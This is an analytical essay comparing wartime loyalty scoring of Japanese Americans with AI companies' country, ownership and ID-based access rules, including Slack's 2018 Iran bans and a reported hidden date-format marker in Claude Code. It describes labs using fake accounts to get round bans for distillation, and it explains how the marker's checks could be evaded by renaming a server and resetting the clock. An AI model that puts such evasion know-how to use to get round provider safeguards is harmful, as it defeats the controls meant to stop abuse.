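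Question 28 was also a problem for the immigrants because they could not naturalise, so a yes would have left them without any nationality. The WRA soon reworded it for them. Some Nisei thought question 28 was a trick, since giving up allegiance to the emperor would imply that they had once had it. Others said no to stay with parents who refused to leave, or because they were furious. One 19-year-old answered no to question 27 and cursed the colonel who asked it, then answered yes to question 28.

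By the WRA's count, 68,018 of the 77,957 people eligible to register, or 87 percent, gave an unqualified yes to question 28, the loyalty question. About 5,300 said no, and the others did not register, left the question blank or qualified their answer. The Densho Encyclopedia's *Questions 27 and 28* puts the number who refused, qualified or said no at about 20,000, but that includes people who did so on question 27. Among Nisei men, more than a fifth did not give an unqualified yes to question 28. DeWitt's command took this as proof that it had been right.

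The answers depended heavily on how the government had treated people. At the Minidoka camp in Idaho, which had the most positive responses of any camp, the director consulted immigrant leaders and allowed a thorough discussion. Officials at Tule Lake in California allowed no questions from the floor, and about 3,000 people there never registered. In Hawaii, where the government had not removed the Japanese population, nearly 10,000 Nisei, about a third of those of draft age, volunteered for the army. In the camps, 1,208 of perhaps 10,000 eligible men volunteered. Hawaii differed in other ways too, but ancestry probably doesn't explain much of that gap, since both groups had the same ancestry.

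People who answered yes could apply to move inland if they had a job and somewhere to live. They had to keep the government informed of their address and could not go home to the coast. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Question of Loyalty* says officials usually counted a qualified answer as a no and mostly disregarded written explanations. The WRA turned Tule Lake into a harsher camp for people it considered disloyal. The agency sent about 8,000 people there because of their answers, according to In Time and Place's *The Loyalty Questionnaire*.

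### How the agencies scored people

The rest of the form asked about work, reading habits, religion and relatives in Japan. Several agencies used these answers to make more elaborate judgments, each for its own purpose. The WRA wanted to get people out of the camps. The Provost Marshal General's Office, which handled military policing and industrial security, worried about sabotage in war plants. The Western Defense Command, DeWitt's headquarters, wanted to keep everyone off the coast. A Japanese American Joint Board, drawn almost entirely from military intelligence, was supposed to coordinate the agencies. It advised the WRA on releases and decided who could work in war plants.

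Officials tried converting the questionnaire answers into points. Muller (2007) found in *American Inquisition* that judo and Buddhism lowered a person's score, while little-league baseball and Christianity raised it.

DeWitt, who had ordered the exclusion, asked whether the Board would presume a person loyal or disloyal if it had no information about them. Presuming loyalty would imply that the exclusion had been a mistake, while presuming disloyalty would mean clearing hardly anyone, because most Nisei were too young to have any record. The Board never answered, and without an agreed starting estimate its scores could not mean much.

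The Board gave up on points, then tried assigning cases to individual members, and finally settled on a list of factors, any one of which could lead to an adverse recommendation. The list kept changing, but it included whether the person:

- was Kibei (American-born but schooled in Japan)
- had refused to register
- was a leader in an organisation that aliens controlled or dominated
- had substantial fixed deposits in Japan.

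None of these is a disloyal act. The apparently neutral factor about organisations weighed more heavily on Japanese Americans than on German Americans, because Japanese immigrants could not become citizens. Almost any temple, farmers' association or language school run by the older generation was therefore under alien control, however long its leaders had lived in California. German immigrants had been free to naturalise, so a similar German club might have had no aliens on its board.

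The Western Defense Command's own research was even cruder. Its staff searched Japanese-language newspapers from 1937 to 1942 for suspicious organisations, then marked down the members and sometimes their close relatives. The staff could treat an organisation as suspicious because it had sent money to Japan for the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, before most of the Nisei were born. They counted 29,704 fixed deposits in Japanese banks and found that 40 percent of adult Nisei had been to Japan. The command stopped after two and a half years because it was short of staff. *Personal Justice Denied* found no sign that the project had uncovered any espionage or sabotage.

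This left the scorers with nothing to test their factors against. A bank can test its factors by comparing borrowers who defaulted with borrowers who repaid. The Board had no group of known Japanese American saboteurs, so it could not find out whether such saboteurs were more likely than other people to be Buddhists or to have savings in Tokyo.

The Board handled nearly 39,000 cases and advised against release in 12,600 of them, or about a third. (*How the American government judged citizens' loyalty during wartime*, from Muller's publisher, UNC Press, says that the agencies declared one citizen in four disloyal.) If Ringle's estimate of under three percent held among the Board's cases, fewer than 1,200 of these people were dangerous. At least nine in ten of the recommendations against release would then have been wrong, even if the Board had caught every dangerous person.

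The WRA made the final decision on releases, and it ignored about half of the Board's adverse recommendations. None of the more than 6,000 people it released this way committed espionage or sabotage. If three percent of them had been agents, there would have been about 180. This is good but imperfect evidence against the Board, because the WRA presumably released the people it found least worrying, and an agent in Chicago might have had little to sabotage. Nobody could learn whether the Board was right about those who stayed in the camps, because they had no chance to show what they would have done if released.

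In a postwar analysis, the Western Defense Command made a serious argument for strictness. It said that wrongly acquitting a thief usually puts one more victim at risk, whereas clearing a spy may lead to thousands of deaths. It considered ordinary standards of proof too "slipshod" for wartime. Acting on weaker evidence does make sense when missing a spy could do that much harm, but it helps only if the evidence separates spies from other people at least a little. Otherwise, a stricter board will catch spies no better than if it locked up the same number of people at random.

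### Two men with the same record

Imagine two men, Tom and Kenji, both born in Sacramento in 1920 to Japanese immigrants. Both worked in a grocery, neither had broken the law, and both reported for removal on the day the army told them to. Both answered yes to questions 27 and 28. Suppose each of the four traits Muller mentions counts for one point.

| | Tom | Kenji |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct and answers to 27 and 28 | Same | Same |
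| Religion | Methodist, +1 | Buddhist, −1 |
| Sport as a boy | Baseball, +1 | Judo, −1 |
| Total from cultural ties | +2 | −2 |
| School in Japan | None | Age 8 to 14, so he is Kibei |
| Joint Board's likely advice | Release | Do not release |

The four-point gap comes entirely from how their families lived. Kenji also fails the Board's later test because his parents sent him to school in Japan when he was eight. Tom might have failed it too if he had been treasurer of a Japanese Methodist church, since its elders were probably immigrants as well.

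Suppose Buddhism were still weak evidence, and 70 percent of would-be saboteurs were Buddhists, compared with 50 percent of everyone else in the community. The likelihood ratio would be 1.4. Learning that Kenji is a Buddhist would then raise the chance that he is dangerous from Ringle's three percent to about four percent. If judo and Japanese schooling had the same ratio, all three traits together would raise it to about eight percent. Eight percent is too high, because the traits tend to occur in the same families and so are not independent.

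An individual's file can therefore contain a judgment about a group. One way to check is to change the signs of ancestry, keep the person's conduct the same, and see whether the score changes. An AI provider could run the same test on its risk scores by varying a user's language or nationality.

The scores were still better than no review. The Board recommended over 25,000 people for release, and the WRA let about 34,500 leave the camps indefinitely in 1943 and 1944. DeWitt's group rule would have kept all of them confined until the war ended.

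### Ex parte Endo

Even people the government considered loyal could not go home. By the spring of 1943, McCloy and his superiors had privately concluded that there was no military reason to keep loyal people away from the coast. But the Secretary of War waited until May 1944 to recommend ending the exclusion, and Roosevelt waited until after that year's election to act.

Mitsuye Endo, a clerk at California's motor vehicle department, was one of the people still in the camps. She had petitioned for release in July 1942. Her lawyer chose her because she seemed assimilated, as a practising Christian who spoke no Japanese, had never been to Japan and had a brother in the US Army. She would have done well on the point systems for much the same reasons. A Buddhist who had gone to school in Hiroshima could have been just as loyal but would have been a riskier plaintiff.

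A district judge took a year to deny Endo's petition and gave no explanation. The WRA offered to release her if she agreed to stay away from the coast, but she refused and stayed in camp so that her case could continue. By the time it reached the Supreme Court, the government had conceded that she was loyal and law-abiding, but it still wanted to hold her because of how other people might react. According to *Ex Parte Endo Trial*, it warned of a "disorderly migration of unwanted people to unprepared communities".

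The justices ruled unanimously for Endo on 18 December 1944, the day they upheld Korematsu's conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944) explains that the WRA's power over the people in the camps came from Roosevelt's executive order, which Congress had ratified, and that the only purpose of those measures was to prevent espionage and sabotage. Justice Douglas reasoned that a loyal person is by definition neither a spy nor a saboteur, so detaining loyal people did not serve that purpose. The Court therefore would not read the order as implying a power to detain them.

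Douglas did not decide whether the Constitution allowed the camps. He also left open "whatever power the War Relocation Authority may have to detain other classes of citizens". Endo won because the government had already admitted that she was loyal, and the Court did not consider how officials should determine a detainee's loyalty when the government disputed it. The decision therefore did little for someone like Kenji, whose file listed him as disloyal.

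The administration knew the ruling was coming and revoked the mass exclusion the day before. The Western Defense Command then drew up a list of individuals who still could not return. Muller describes three challenges to the list in 1945. Ruth Shiramizu was the widow of a soldier with a Purple Heart, and Masaru Baba was an honourably discharged veteran. The government let both go home so that no court would decide their cases. George Ochikubo, a dentist from Oakland, went to trial and lost after military witnesses lied under oath.

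### When a tie is evidence

Some ties to a foreign country are evidence about the person. A man who had volunteered for the Japanese army as an adult would have had military training and friends in the enemy's ranks, both by his own choice. An investigator who ignored his service in 1943 would have been negligent. The service would have been just as relevant if the volunteer had no Japanese ancestry.

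The questionnaire's item on military training was not very precise. The copy in *A Question of Loyalty* has a single line for training "such as R.O.T.C. or Gunji Kyoren". R.O.T.C. is a course for future officers at American colleges, while Gunji Kyoren was the drill that Japanese secondary schools gave to boys, which a Kibei teenager could hardly have refused. An answer on that line could therefore describe an adult's decision or a school requirement, and an official would have had to ask which it was.

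Schooling in Japan is harder to interpret. Muller, in *Inference or Impact?* (2003), accepts that there may have been some basis for expecting mixed loyalties among Kibei who grew up more immersed in Japanese culture than American. But the government also inferred a willingness to commit sabotage from mixed loyalties, and Muller finds no foundation for inferring nearly as much as it did. Even the first inference could be wrong. Curtis Munson, who investigated the West Coast's Japanese population for the White House, reported that people considered the Kibei the most dangerous group. Yet in *Japanese on the West Coast* (1941), he also wrote that many Nisei who went to Japan after an American childhood came back more loyal to the United States, and he repeated a saying that a trip to Japan was all a Nisei needed to become a loyal American. A form that subtracts points for time in Japan would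 rate those people as less loyal because of a trip that had made them more loyal.

How much a tie should count also depends on what officials do with it. Muller imagines a government that tested everyone's loyalty case by case in 1942 and sent only those who failed to the camps. He thinks this would still have been a tragedy, partly because officials would have given themselves the benefit of every doubt. He thinks that only asking people of Japanese ancestry some extra questions before letting them near a military base or selling them explosives would have been a mistake, but a far smaller one. He doubts governments can be trusted to stop at such measures in a crisis. In 1942, the restrictions went from a curfew to indefinite detention in about six months.

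## AI companies' bans by country and company ownership

The broadest restrictions that AI companies publish depend on where a user is and, at Anthropic, on who owns the company the user works for. They don't depend on the user's religion, schooling or savings, which the wartime loyalty boards used to score people.

### Lists of supported countries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the countries where people may use their models. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded countries, so readers have to infer them from what is missing. The list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran but includes Taiwan. It also omits some countries that are not American adversaries, such as Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although it includes the Republic of the Congo. Afghanistan is on OpenAI's list for developers but not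 on Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" but does not explain which of these applies to Ethiopia.

Google's list covers AI Studio and the Gemini API, which developers use to build on its models. Google suggests that people in unlisted countries try the version it offers through its cloud business, so the list is probably not mainly a security measure.

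A rule about location treats people of the same ancestry differently depending on where they are. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend an account used from an unsupported country. A French tourist in Shanghai can therefore lose access while a Chinese student in Lyon keeps it. This is close to the fire line in Justice Roberts's Korematsu dissent. But OpenAI also blocks anyone who uses a payment method from an unsupported country, so the student loses access if she pays with a card from her bank in China, even though she is in a supported country.

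### Anthropic's ownership rule

Under the lists, a firm in Beijing could not use Claude, but its subsidiary in Singapore could. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred all organisations controlled, through ownership, from an unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate". That includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

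Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned entities the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The ban also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The Decoder's article cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected, and puts the estimated cost to Anthropic in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

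Whether a company exceeds the ownership limit can depend on how indirect ownership is calculated. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 percent of a German one. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the German company, which is under the limit. But the Beijing company still controls the German company, because it can outvote the Singapore company's other shareholders, and the Singapore company can outvote the German company's. Anthropic's announcement gives no method of calculation, but Anthropic's stated concern is control, so the rule presumably bars the German company.

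In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported regions policy and found them identical (*Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban*, 2026). According to Meduza, the policy excludes people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake.

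### Two kinds of reason

Anthropic's main reason for the ownership rule is that companies controlled by an authoritarian state face laws that can force them to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. Anthropic argues that these companies would find it hard to refuse, wherever they operate and whatever their employees prefer. A subsidiary with access to Claude could also build applications that end up serving the state's military and intelligence services. Such companies could use Anthropic's models to advance their own AI, for example through distillation, and compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic presents the rule as a way to make powerful AI serve democratic interests, and campaigns for strong export controls for the same reason.

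The argument from compulsion is that the Chinese government could later force even an honest firm to cooperate. Anthropic can therefore exclude a firm while accepting that it is honest and that an investigator could establish this. Unlike the army's arguments in 1942, this one does not depend on how hard it is to sort people. It also does not assume that Chinese people are disloyal, dishonest or fond of their government. A drawback is that the restriction has no end date and would last as long as the laws that allow the compulsion.

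Only some firms distil models, so in this argument Chinese ownership is an identity proxy for a firm's likely conduct. Anthropic therefore needs evidence about how often Chinese-owned firms distil its models and whether it could identify those that do by a narrower method.

Keeping Chinese companies from competing with American ones is a commercial and strategic aim, and it gives Anthropic an interest in the outcome. But the company expected to lose revenue under the rule, at least at first.

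### The distillation allegations

Anthropic published its main evidence after the rule. In February 2026 it accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Anthropic said the campaigns concentrated on complex reasoning, coding and using software tools, which it regards as Claude's particular strengths. The company had cut off the access points it knew about but had not announced any lawsuits.

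Fortune's article includes no response from the three laboratories. It includes some unsympathetic reactions to Anthropic, which had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over claims that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That agreement may make Anthropic's complaint seem ironic, but it is not evidence of who ran the accounts.

In June, Anthropic alleged in a letter to US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used thousands of fake accounts to generate tens of millions of exchanges, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. The article gives no reply from Alibaba. The figure of 151 million came in September.

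If Anthropic is right that several leading Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude on a huge scale, excluding those laboratories and their subsidiaries is justified. But the distillation is much weaker evidence about everyone else the rule covers. Chinese companies own tens of thousands of firms abroad, from shipping agents to restaurants. If there are 40,000 such firms, and each of the seven laboratories Anthropic had counted by September controls 100 of them, which is probably an overestimate, then fewer than 2 percent of the excluded firms belong to those laboratories.

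The allegations also show that the ownership rule can do little on its own to stop a laboratory willing to create thousands of fraudulent accounts. The rule mostly binds companies that apply under their real names. It does stop a large Chinese group from openly signing a contract through its Singapore office, and it gives Anthropic grounds to close accounts without proving what the users did with them.

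### How far this is from exclusion by ancestry

Justice Jackson objected that nobody can resign from a race, but an engineer at ByteDance's Dublin office can leave the company. ByteDance could also sell the office, and the engineers could then use Claude without changing their names, religions or passports. The burden is also far lighter than in Korematsu, because an excluded firm loses one supplier's product and can use Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek instead.

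Ownership is also easier to establish than loyalty, because a company's share register usually shows who owns it. A firm that Anthropic excludes by mistake can provide its register as evidence.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens as well as organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If being subject to that law is enough to exclude a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, Anthropic needs a reason why it isn't enough to exclude a Chinese citizen in Seattle. Otherwise the argument for excluding companies by ownership also supports excluding people by nationality.

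The best reason to treat companies differently from individuals is that the Chinese government has far more leverage over a company. It can withdraw a parent company's licences, seize its assets or arrest its executives, and the parent can order the subsidiary to hand over whatever it has. An engineer in Seattle is much harder to reach, although relatives in China may make her vulnerable. This is a difference of degree, and people could easily lose sight of it in a crisis. Anthropic's published rules do not ban individuals because of their citizenship.

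### Employees, founders and harmless firms

The rule applies to organisations, but it also affects their employees, who usually have no say in who owns the company. An engineer with other offers can realistically resign, but that is much harder for a clerk who needs the job. According to Meduza's summary, employees of companies registered in an unsupported region are excluded even when they live elsewhere. Meduza does not distinguish between work and private accounts, so it is unclear whether these employees may use Claude at home.

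Whether a founder of Chinese origin living abroad can use Claude depends on who owns and controls her company. A woman who moved from Shenzhen to California as a student and owns her startup outright can use it. She still can if she sells 20 percent to a Chinese investor, unless the investor also gains control in another way, such as through the right to appoint most of the board. She can't if she sells 51 percent to a company in Shenzhen.

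The rule is harder to apply to a founder who has emigrated but kept Chinese citizenship. Meduza refers to stakes held by people "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* refers to a majority stake held by people or organisations "there". A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a company there can use Claude under EconoTimes' version, but might not be able to under a broad reading of Meduza's. Both outlets are paraphrasing. EconoTimes' version fits Anthropic's reasoning better, because Anthropic is concerned about control by a foreign jurisdiction, and the broad reading would make a company's access depend on its owners' origins.

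In April 2026, The Information reported on how Anthropic's new identity checks affected Chinese founders. Its example was a co-founder of an AI startup in Beijing who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the week after the checks began. He did not know whether the checks were the cause, and he switched to OpenAI's Codex over the weekend. According to The Information, OpenAI also prohibited customers in adversary countries but did not require identification. The country list already excluded this founder because he was in Beijing. His case is evidence that Anthropic may have begun enforcing an existing rule more strictly, but not about founders of Chinese origin in other countries.

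The case for the rule is weakest when it applies to a harmless firm. A furniture shop in Milan that is 60 percent owned by a Shanghai chain might want Claude to answer customers' emails in Italian. The Chinese government could in principle force the chain to hand over those emails, but it could do that whichever model had drafted the replies. The shop would also lack the expertise and computers to train a rival to Claude. Anthropic's 2025 announcement contains no exemption for such firms.

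By contrast, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) concerns how people use the models, and it does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business that complies with it. If a firm may have broken the policy, Anthropic can warn it or limit its use before ending its access. A weapons manufacturer therefore has a chance to show that its use is permissible, which the furniture shop does not have.

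The simpler rule has some merit. A provider that exempted small firms would have to check that they were really small and that nobody at the parent company was using their accounts, and the owners with the most to gain from an exemption would also have the best lawyers. Still, a provider could let harmless subsidiaries use older models, or limit the volume of their requests, which would leave little worth stealing. This would reduce the risk of distillation more than the risk of state compulsion, because a state could still misuse a small amount of access to a powerful model. But fewer people would suffer for other companies' behaviour.

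### Identity checks and appeals

Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026. It may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or during routine integrity, safety and compliance checks. Access from an unsupported region and unauthorised resale can also lead to a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. In July, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was tightening enforcement after Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had used Claude Code without authorisation. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, formalised the checks for free and paid consumer accounts. Anthropic now also verifies businesses.

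An outside company, Persona, collects the ID and any selfie. Anthropic accepts original passports, driving licences and national identity cards "from most countries", but not photocopies, digital IDs or temporary papers. It says that Persona stores the images, that Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal, and that it does not train its models on them. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) claimed that the checks shut out Chinese people without passports, but Anthropic's published list of accepted documents also includes national identity cards.

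Passports and driving licences are an odd way to help enforce rules about location and ownership. A passport shows citizenship. A driving licence is better evidence of where someone lives, though it may be out of date. Neither shows who owns the holder's employer, and a business registration number is much more useful for that.

An Anthropic user who fails a check because of a blurry photograph or an expired document can try again and then contact support, while a banned user has to fill in an appeal form for the company's Safeguards team. Anthropic has since removed unsupported locations from the reasons for a ban on its help page. The only examples there now are repeated violations of the Usage Policy or the terms of service. Those terms incorporate the policy on supported regions, so location is presumably still a ground for a ban, but banned users now learn less from the page about what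 they could dispute.

Businesses have stronger rights on paper than individuals do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer take a dispute to binding arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin after 45 days of informal negotiation. They also require Anthropic to give 30 days' notice if it ends a contract for its own convenience. But Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the regional policy. It promises reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has cured the problem, "where curable". A customer suspended for its ownership would have to find a buyer, which is much harder than ceasing to send forbidden prompts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow it to suspend an individual's access without notice and limit its liability to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater.

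### Complaints about Russian passports

Anthropic's own pages confirm that it bans people for their location. Whether it also bans them for their citizenship is much less certain.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes complaints from Russians who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a passport. One lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia, which are also supported, described similar problems. One of them published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, which said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding, but did not name a violation. Another user appealed and lost.

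Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published the story in late October. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone causes the bans or that the letter is authentic. Anthropic's published rules do not mention citizenship.

The timing strongly suggests that the passports led to the bans, but there are other explanations. Anthropic may have asked these users for identification because something about their accounts already looked wrong, such as a sign-up from Russia years earlier. It might then have banned them no matter which document they uploaded. People who passed the check had no reason to complain on Reddit, so the complaints don't show what share of Russians abroad lost their accounts.

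Chinese users have had mixed results, which is evidence that Anthropic does not simply ban passports from unsupported countries. EconoTimes reports that some users kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports. Another user said that Anthropic approved their account on 31 October and closed it after a second review on 12 November. Anthropic could treat Russian and Chinese passports differently, but nothing it has published suggests that it does.

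If Anthropic does use passports to infer where people live, the inference is least reliable for the people who complained. Suppose it has flagged 100 accounts that appear to be in New Zealand and belong to people with Russian passports. Sixty of these people are in Russia and 40 live in Auckland. Their passports can't help Anthropic tell the two groups apart, and banning all 100 would be a mistake in 40 cases. A New Zealand driving licence, a visa or a lease would help, if Anthropic let people send one before closing their accounts.

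By 12 November, Anthropic had released no totals for identity checks or the account closures that followed. To determine whether nationality affected the closures, it would need to compare how often it banned Russians in New Zealand with how often it banned other foreigners there whose accounts it had flagged for the same reasons.

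## Flagging users by time zone and connection: Slack and Claude Code

A passport is poor evidence of where its holder lives. An IP address seems to be better evidence, because it shows roughly where a device was when it connected. Slack, which runs a workplace messaging service, still misjudged people's locations using IP addresses.

### Slack's sanctions update

On 19 December 2018, Slack updated the system it used to apply US sanctions and trade embargoes to its users. The next day, people with links to Iran found they had lost their accounts. Some lived in Finland, Canada or the United States, according to *Slack is banning some users with links to Iran* (2018), and many had few ties left to Iran. Slack told them in a notice that it had "identified your team/account as originating from one of these countries" and was closing the account immediately.

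Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Slack deletes accounts associated with Iran, apologises to those mistakenly blocked* (2018) mentions a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia and a researcher at the Technical University of Munich. Some users kept their paid accounts but lost access to free public groups, whose administrators reportedly were not told. SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018) relays a BBC report that people had lost accounts after visiting Iran or North Korea, and one user blamed a legal trip to Cuba many years earlier. 9to5Mac quotes a doctoral student in Canada who asked whether Slack was shutting out people of Iranian ethnicity, and "what's their source of info on my ethnicity?"

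Slack's *An apology and an update* (2018) said that the company held no information about users' nationality or ethnicity. It said that Slack worked out their location "principally" from IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, but named no other source. According to Neowin's *Slack bans multiple users with links to Iran despite living abroad already*, Slack confirmed that its system would close a whole workspace if the primary owner had an IP address from an embargoed country. Colleagues who had never been near Iran could therefore lose their workspace too.

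Slack most likely used old logins to decide where accounts were based. A user who had checked messages at her parents' house in Tehran would have left an Iranian IP address in Slack's records, and the new system apparently classified her as living in Iran because of it.

A rule like this can fall almost entirely on one ethnic group without using any data about ethnicity. Suppose a Canadian city has 50,000 Slack users, 1,000 of whom have Iranian parents. Half of those 1,000 have used Slack while visiting Iran, as have 49 of the other 49,000. Closing every account with an Iranian login would shut out 549 people, 500 of them (91 percent) of Iranian descent. All 549 live in Canada, so every closure would be a mistake if the aim was to stop serving people in Iran.

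Boing Boing's *Slack reportedly bans Iranian users, even if they're not in Iran* (2018) quotes Mahsa Alimardani, an Oxford researcher, who called Slack "either incompetent at OFAC interpretation or racist". (OFAC is the US Treasury office that administers sanctions.) Slack's account suggests incompetence, and nothing that has come out since contradicts it. Either way, the users had no obvious way to correct the mistake. Amir Omidi, a software developer, complained in a post reproduced by Packt Hub that he had "no way to prove that I'm not living in Iran".

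By 21 December, Slack had restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake, and it invited anyone still locked out to write in for a review. It also apologised to the people it had meant to cut off, for the way it had done so. It would not say how many users it had affected, according to Associated Press' *Slack* (2018).

Slack also changed the rule. It would soon block connections from embargoed countries, but it would no longer deactivate the accounts of people who travelled there. A visitor to Tehran would lose access to Slack only during the trip. Slack was now using a current IP address to judge a current location, which is about all an address can show, and a mistake would do the user much less harm. IP addresses were no more accurate than before, and someone in Tehran could still get around the block by routing the connection through another country.

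### The marker in Claude Code

Claude Code normally sends a programmer's requests straight to Anthropic. The ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting lets the user send them to a different server, which is useful to the many companies that route their staff's requests through their own gateway. Anthropic's setup guide lists the base URL as one of two settings that every gateway connection needs.

Resellers' customers use the same setting. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that unauthorised sellers asked as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100 a month. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have bought access through similar services to distil Claude.

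On 30 June 2026, a web developer known as Thereallo published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Thereallo had taken apart version 2.1.196 of Claude Code and found that it could alter a line it added to the instructions for the model, the one giving today's date. If the user had set a custom server address, the program made two checks:

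- It looked at the computer's time zone. If this was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the hyphens in the date became slashes.
- It compared the server's name with a list of domains and with eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". A match on either list, or on both, replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three near-identical characters.

Two date formats and four apostrophe characters give eight combinations, or three bits of information. Few people would have noticed the difference on a screen, but software reading the request could detect it.

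Anthropic had scrambled the two lists so that a simple text search would not find them. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 domains. Some belong to large Chinese companies such as Baidu and JD.com, and others to services with names like claude-opus.top. The first entry is "cn". In the code Thereallo published, a server matches if its name ends in a listed domain, so this entry covers every address under China's national domain. A European carmaker whose Shanghai office ran its gateway on a .cn address would have received the same mark as a reseller.

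### When it began and ended

Reports differ on who found the marker. Belanger credits Thereallo, while The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777. According to KOCPC, LegitMichel777 started looking because a remote-control feature stopped working when he connected through a proxy. He and Thereallo published their findings at about the same time, and both examined version 2.1.196. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that a security researcher, Adnane Khan, then confirmed the behaviour in that version and two earlier ones.

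Sources also disagree about when the marker was introduced. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March", meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Agentpedia calls the March date unconfirmed because it found no quotation from Anthropic, but The Decoder prints one. The Reddit post traced the code to version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April, and Schmalbach found the marker in that version but not in the one before it. Most likely the team began the experiment in March and the code reached the public on 2 April. *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, wrongly places the Reddit post itself in March, since Thereallo's copy of version 2.1.196 carries a signature dated 29 June.

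Shihipar added that the team had since added stronger protections, had "been meaning to take this down for a while", and would remove the code in the next day's release. Agentpedia reports that version 2.1.197 came out early on 1 July and that the public changelog did not mention the removal. The Chinese site DoNews gave the release date as 2 July in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), probably because Shihipar was writing from a time zone where it was still 30 June. The marker was in public releases for about three months.

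### What the time zone and the server address measure

Most computers set their time zone by location, but the owner can choose any zone. A mainland Chinese setting is fairly good evidence that a computer is in mainland China. The check used the zone's name, not just the hour, so it could distinguish Shanghai from Taipei, Singapore and Perth, which keep the same time.

Time zone does not work as a proxy for ancestry. It misses people of Chinese descent in Vancouver or Jakarta, and it picks up a Korean engineer working in Shanghai and a French tourist in China whose laptop updates its time zone automatically. The zone most closely tied to ethnicity was Asia/Urumqi, the local time that many Uyghurs in Xinjiang use instead of official Beijing time. But the program gave Urumqi time and Beijing time the same mark, so the mark could not single out Uyghurs.

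The omissions support Anthropic's explanation. Hong Kong has its own named time zone and Anthropic does not serve it, yet the check omitted its time zone and those of Moscow and Tehran. A tool for finding everyone in an unsupported country would have included them.

For finding distillers, a Chinese time zone is weak evidence by itself, and the custom address did most of the narrowing. The program made no mark at all on requests that went straight to Anthropic, even from a computer in Shanghai. Following Thereallo's code for some imaginary users gives these results:

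| User | Server address | Time zone | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Seattle | Anthropic's own | Los Angeles | None |
| Programmer living in Shanghai | Anthropic's own | Shanghai | None |
| German engineer visiting Shanghai | Employer's gateway, not listed | Shanghai | Time zone |
| Student in Berlin using a cheap reseller | Listed domain | Berlin | Domain |
| Researcher at a Chinese laboratory | Name contains a laboratory keyword | Shanghai | Keyword and time zone |
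| The same researcher after renaming the server and changing the clock | Not listed | Singapore | None |

The extra conditions can make flagging more precise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 computers set to Chinese time run Claude Code, and 200 of them work for resellers or distillers. Flagging all 10,000 would have a precision of 2 percent. If 1,000 of the computers use a custom address, including 180 of the 200, flagging only those raises precision to 18 percent. If 300 of the 1,000 connect through a listed domain, including 150 of the 200, flagging only those raises precision to 50 percent but misses 50 of the 200.

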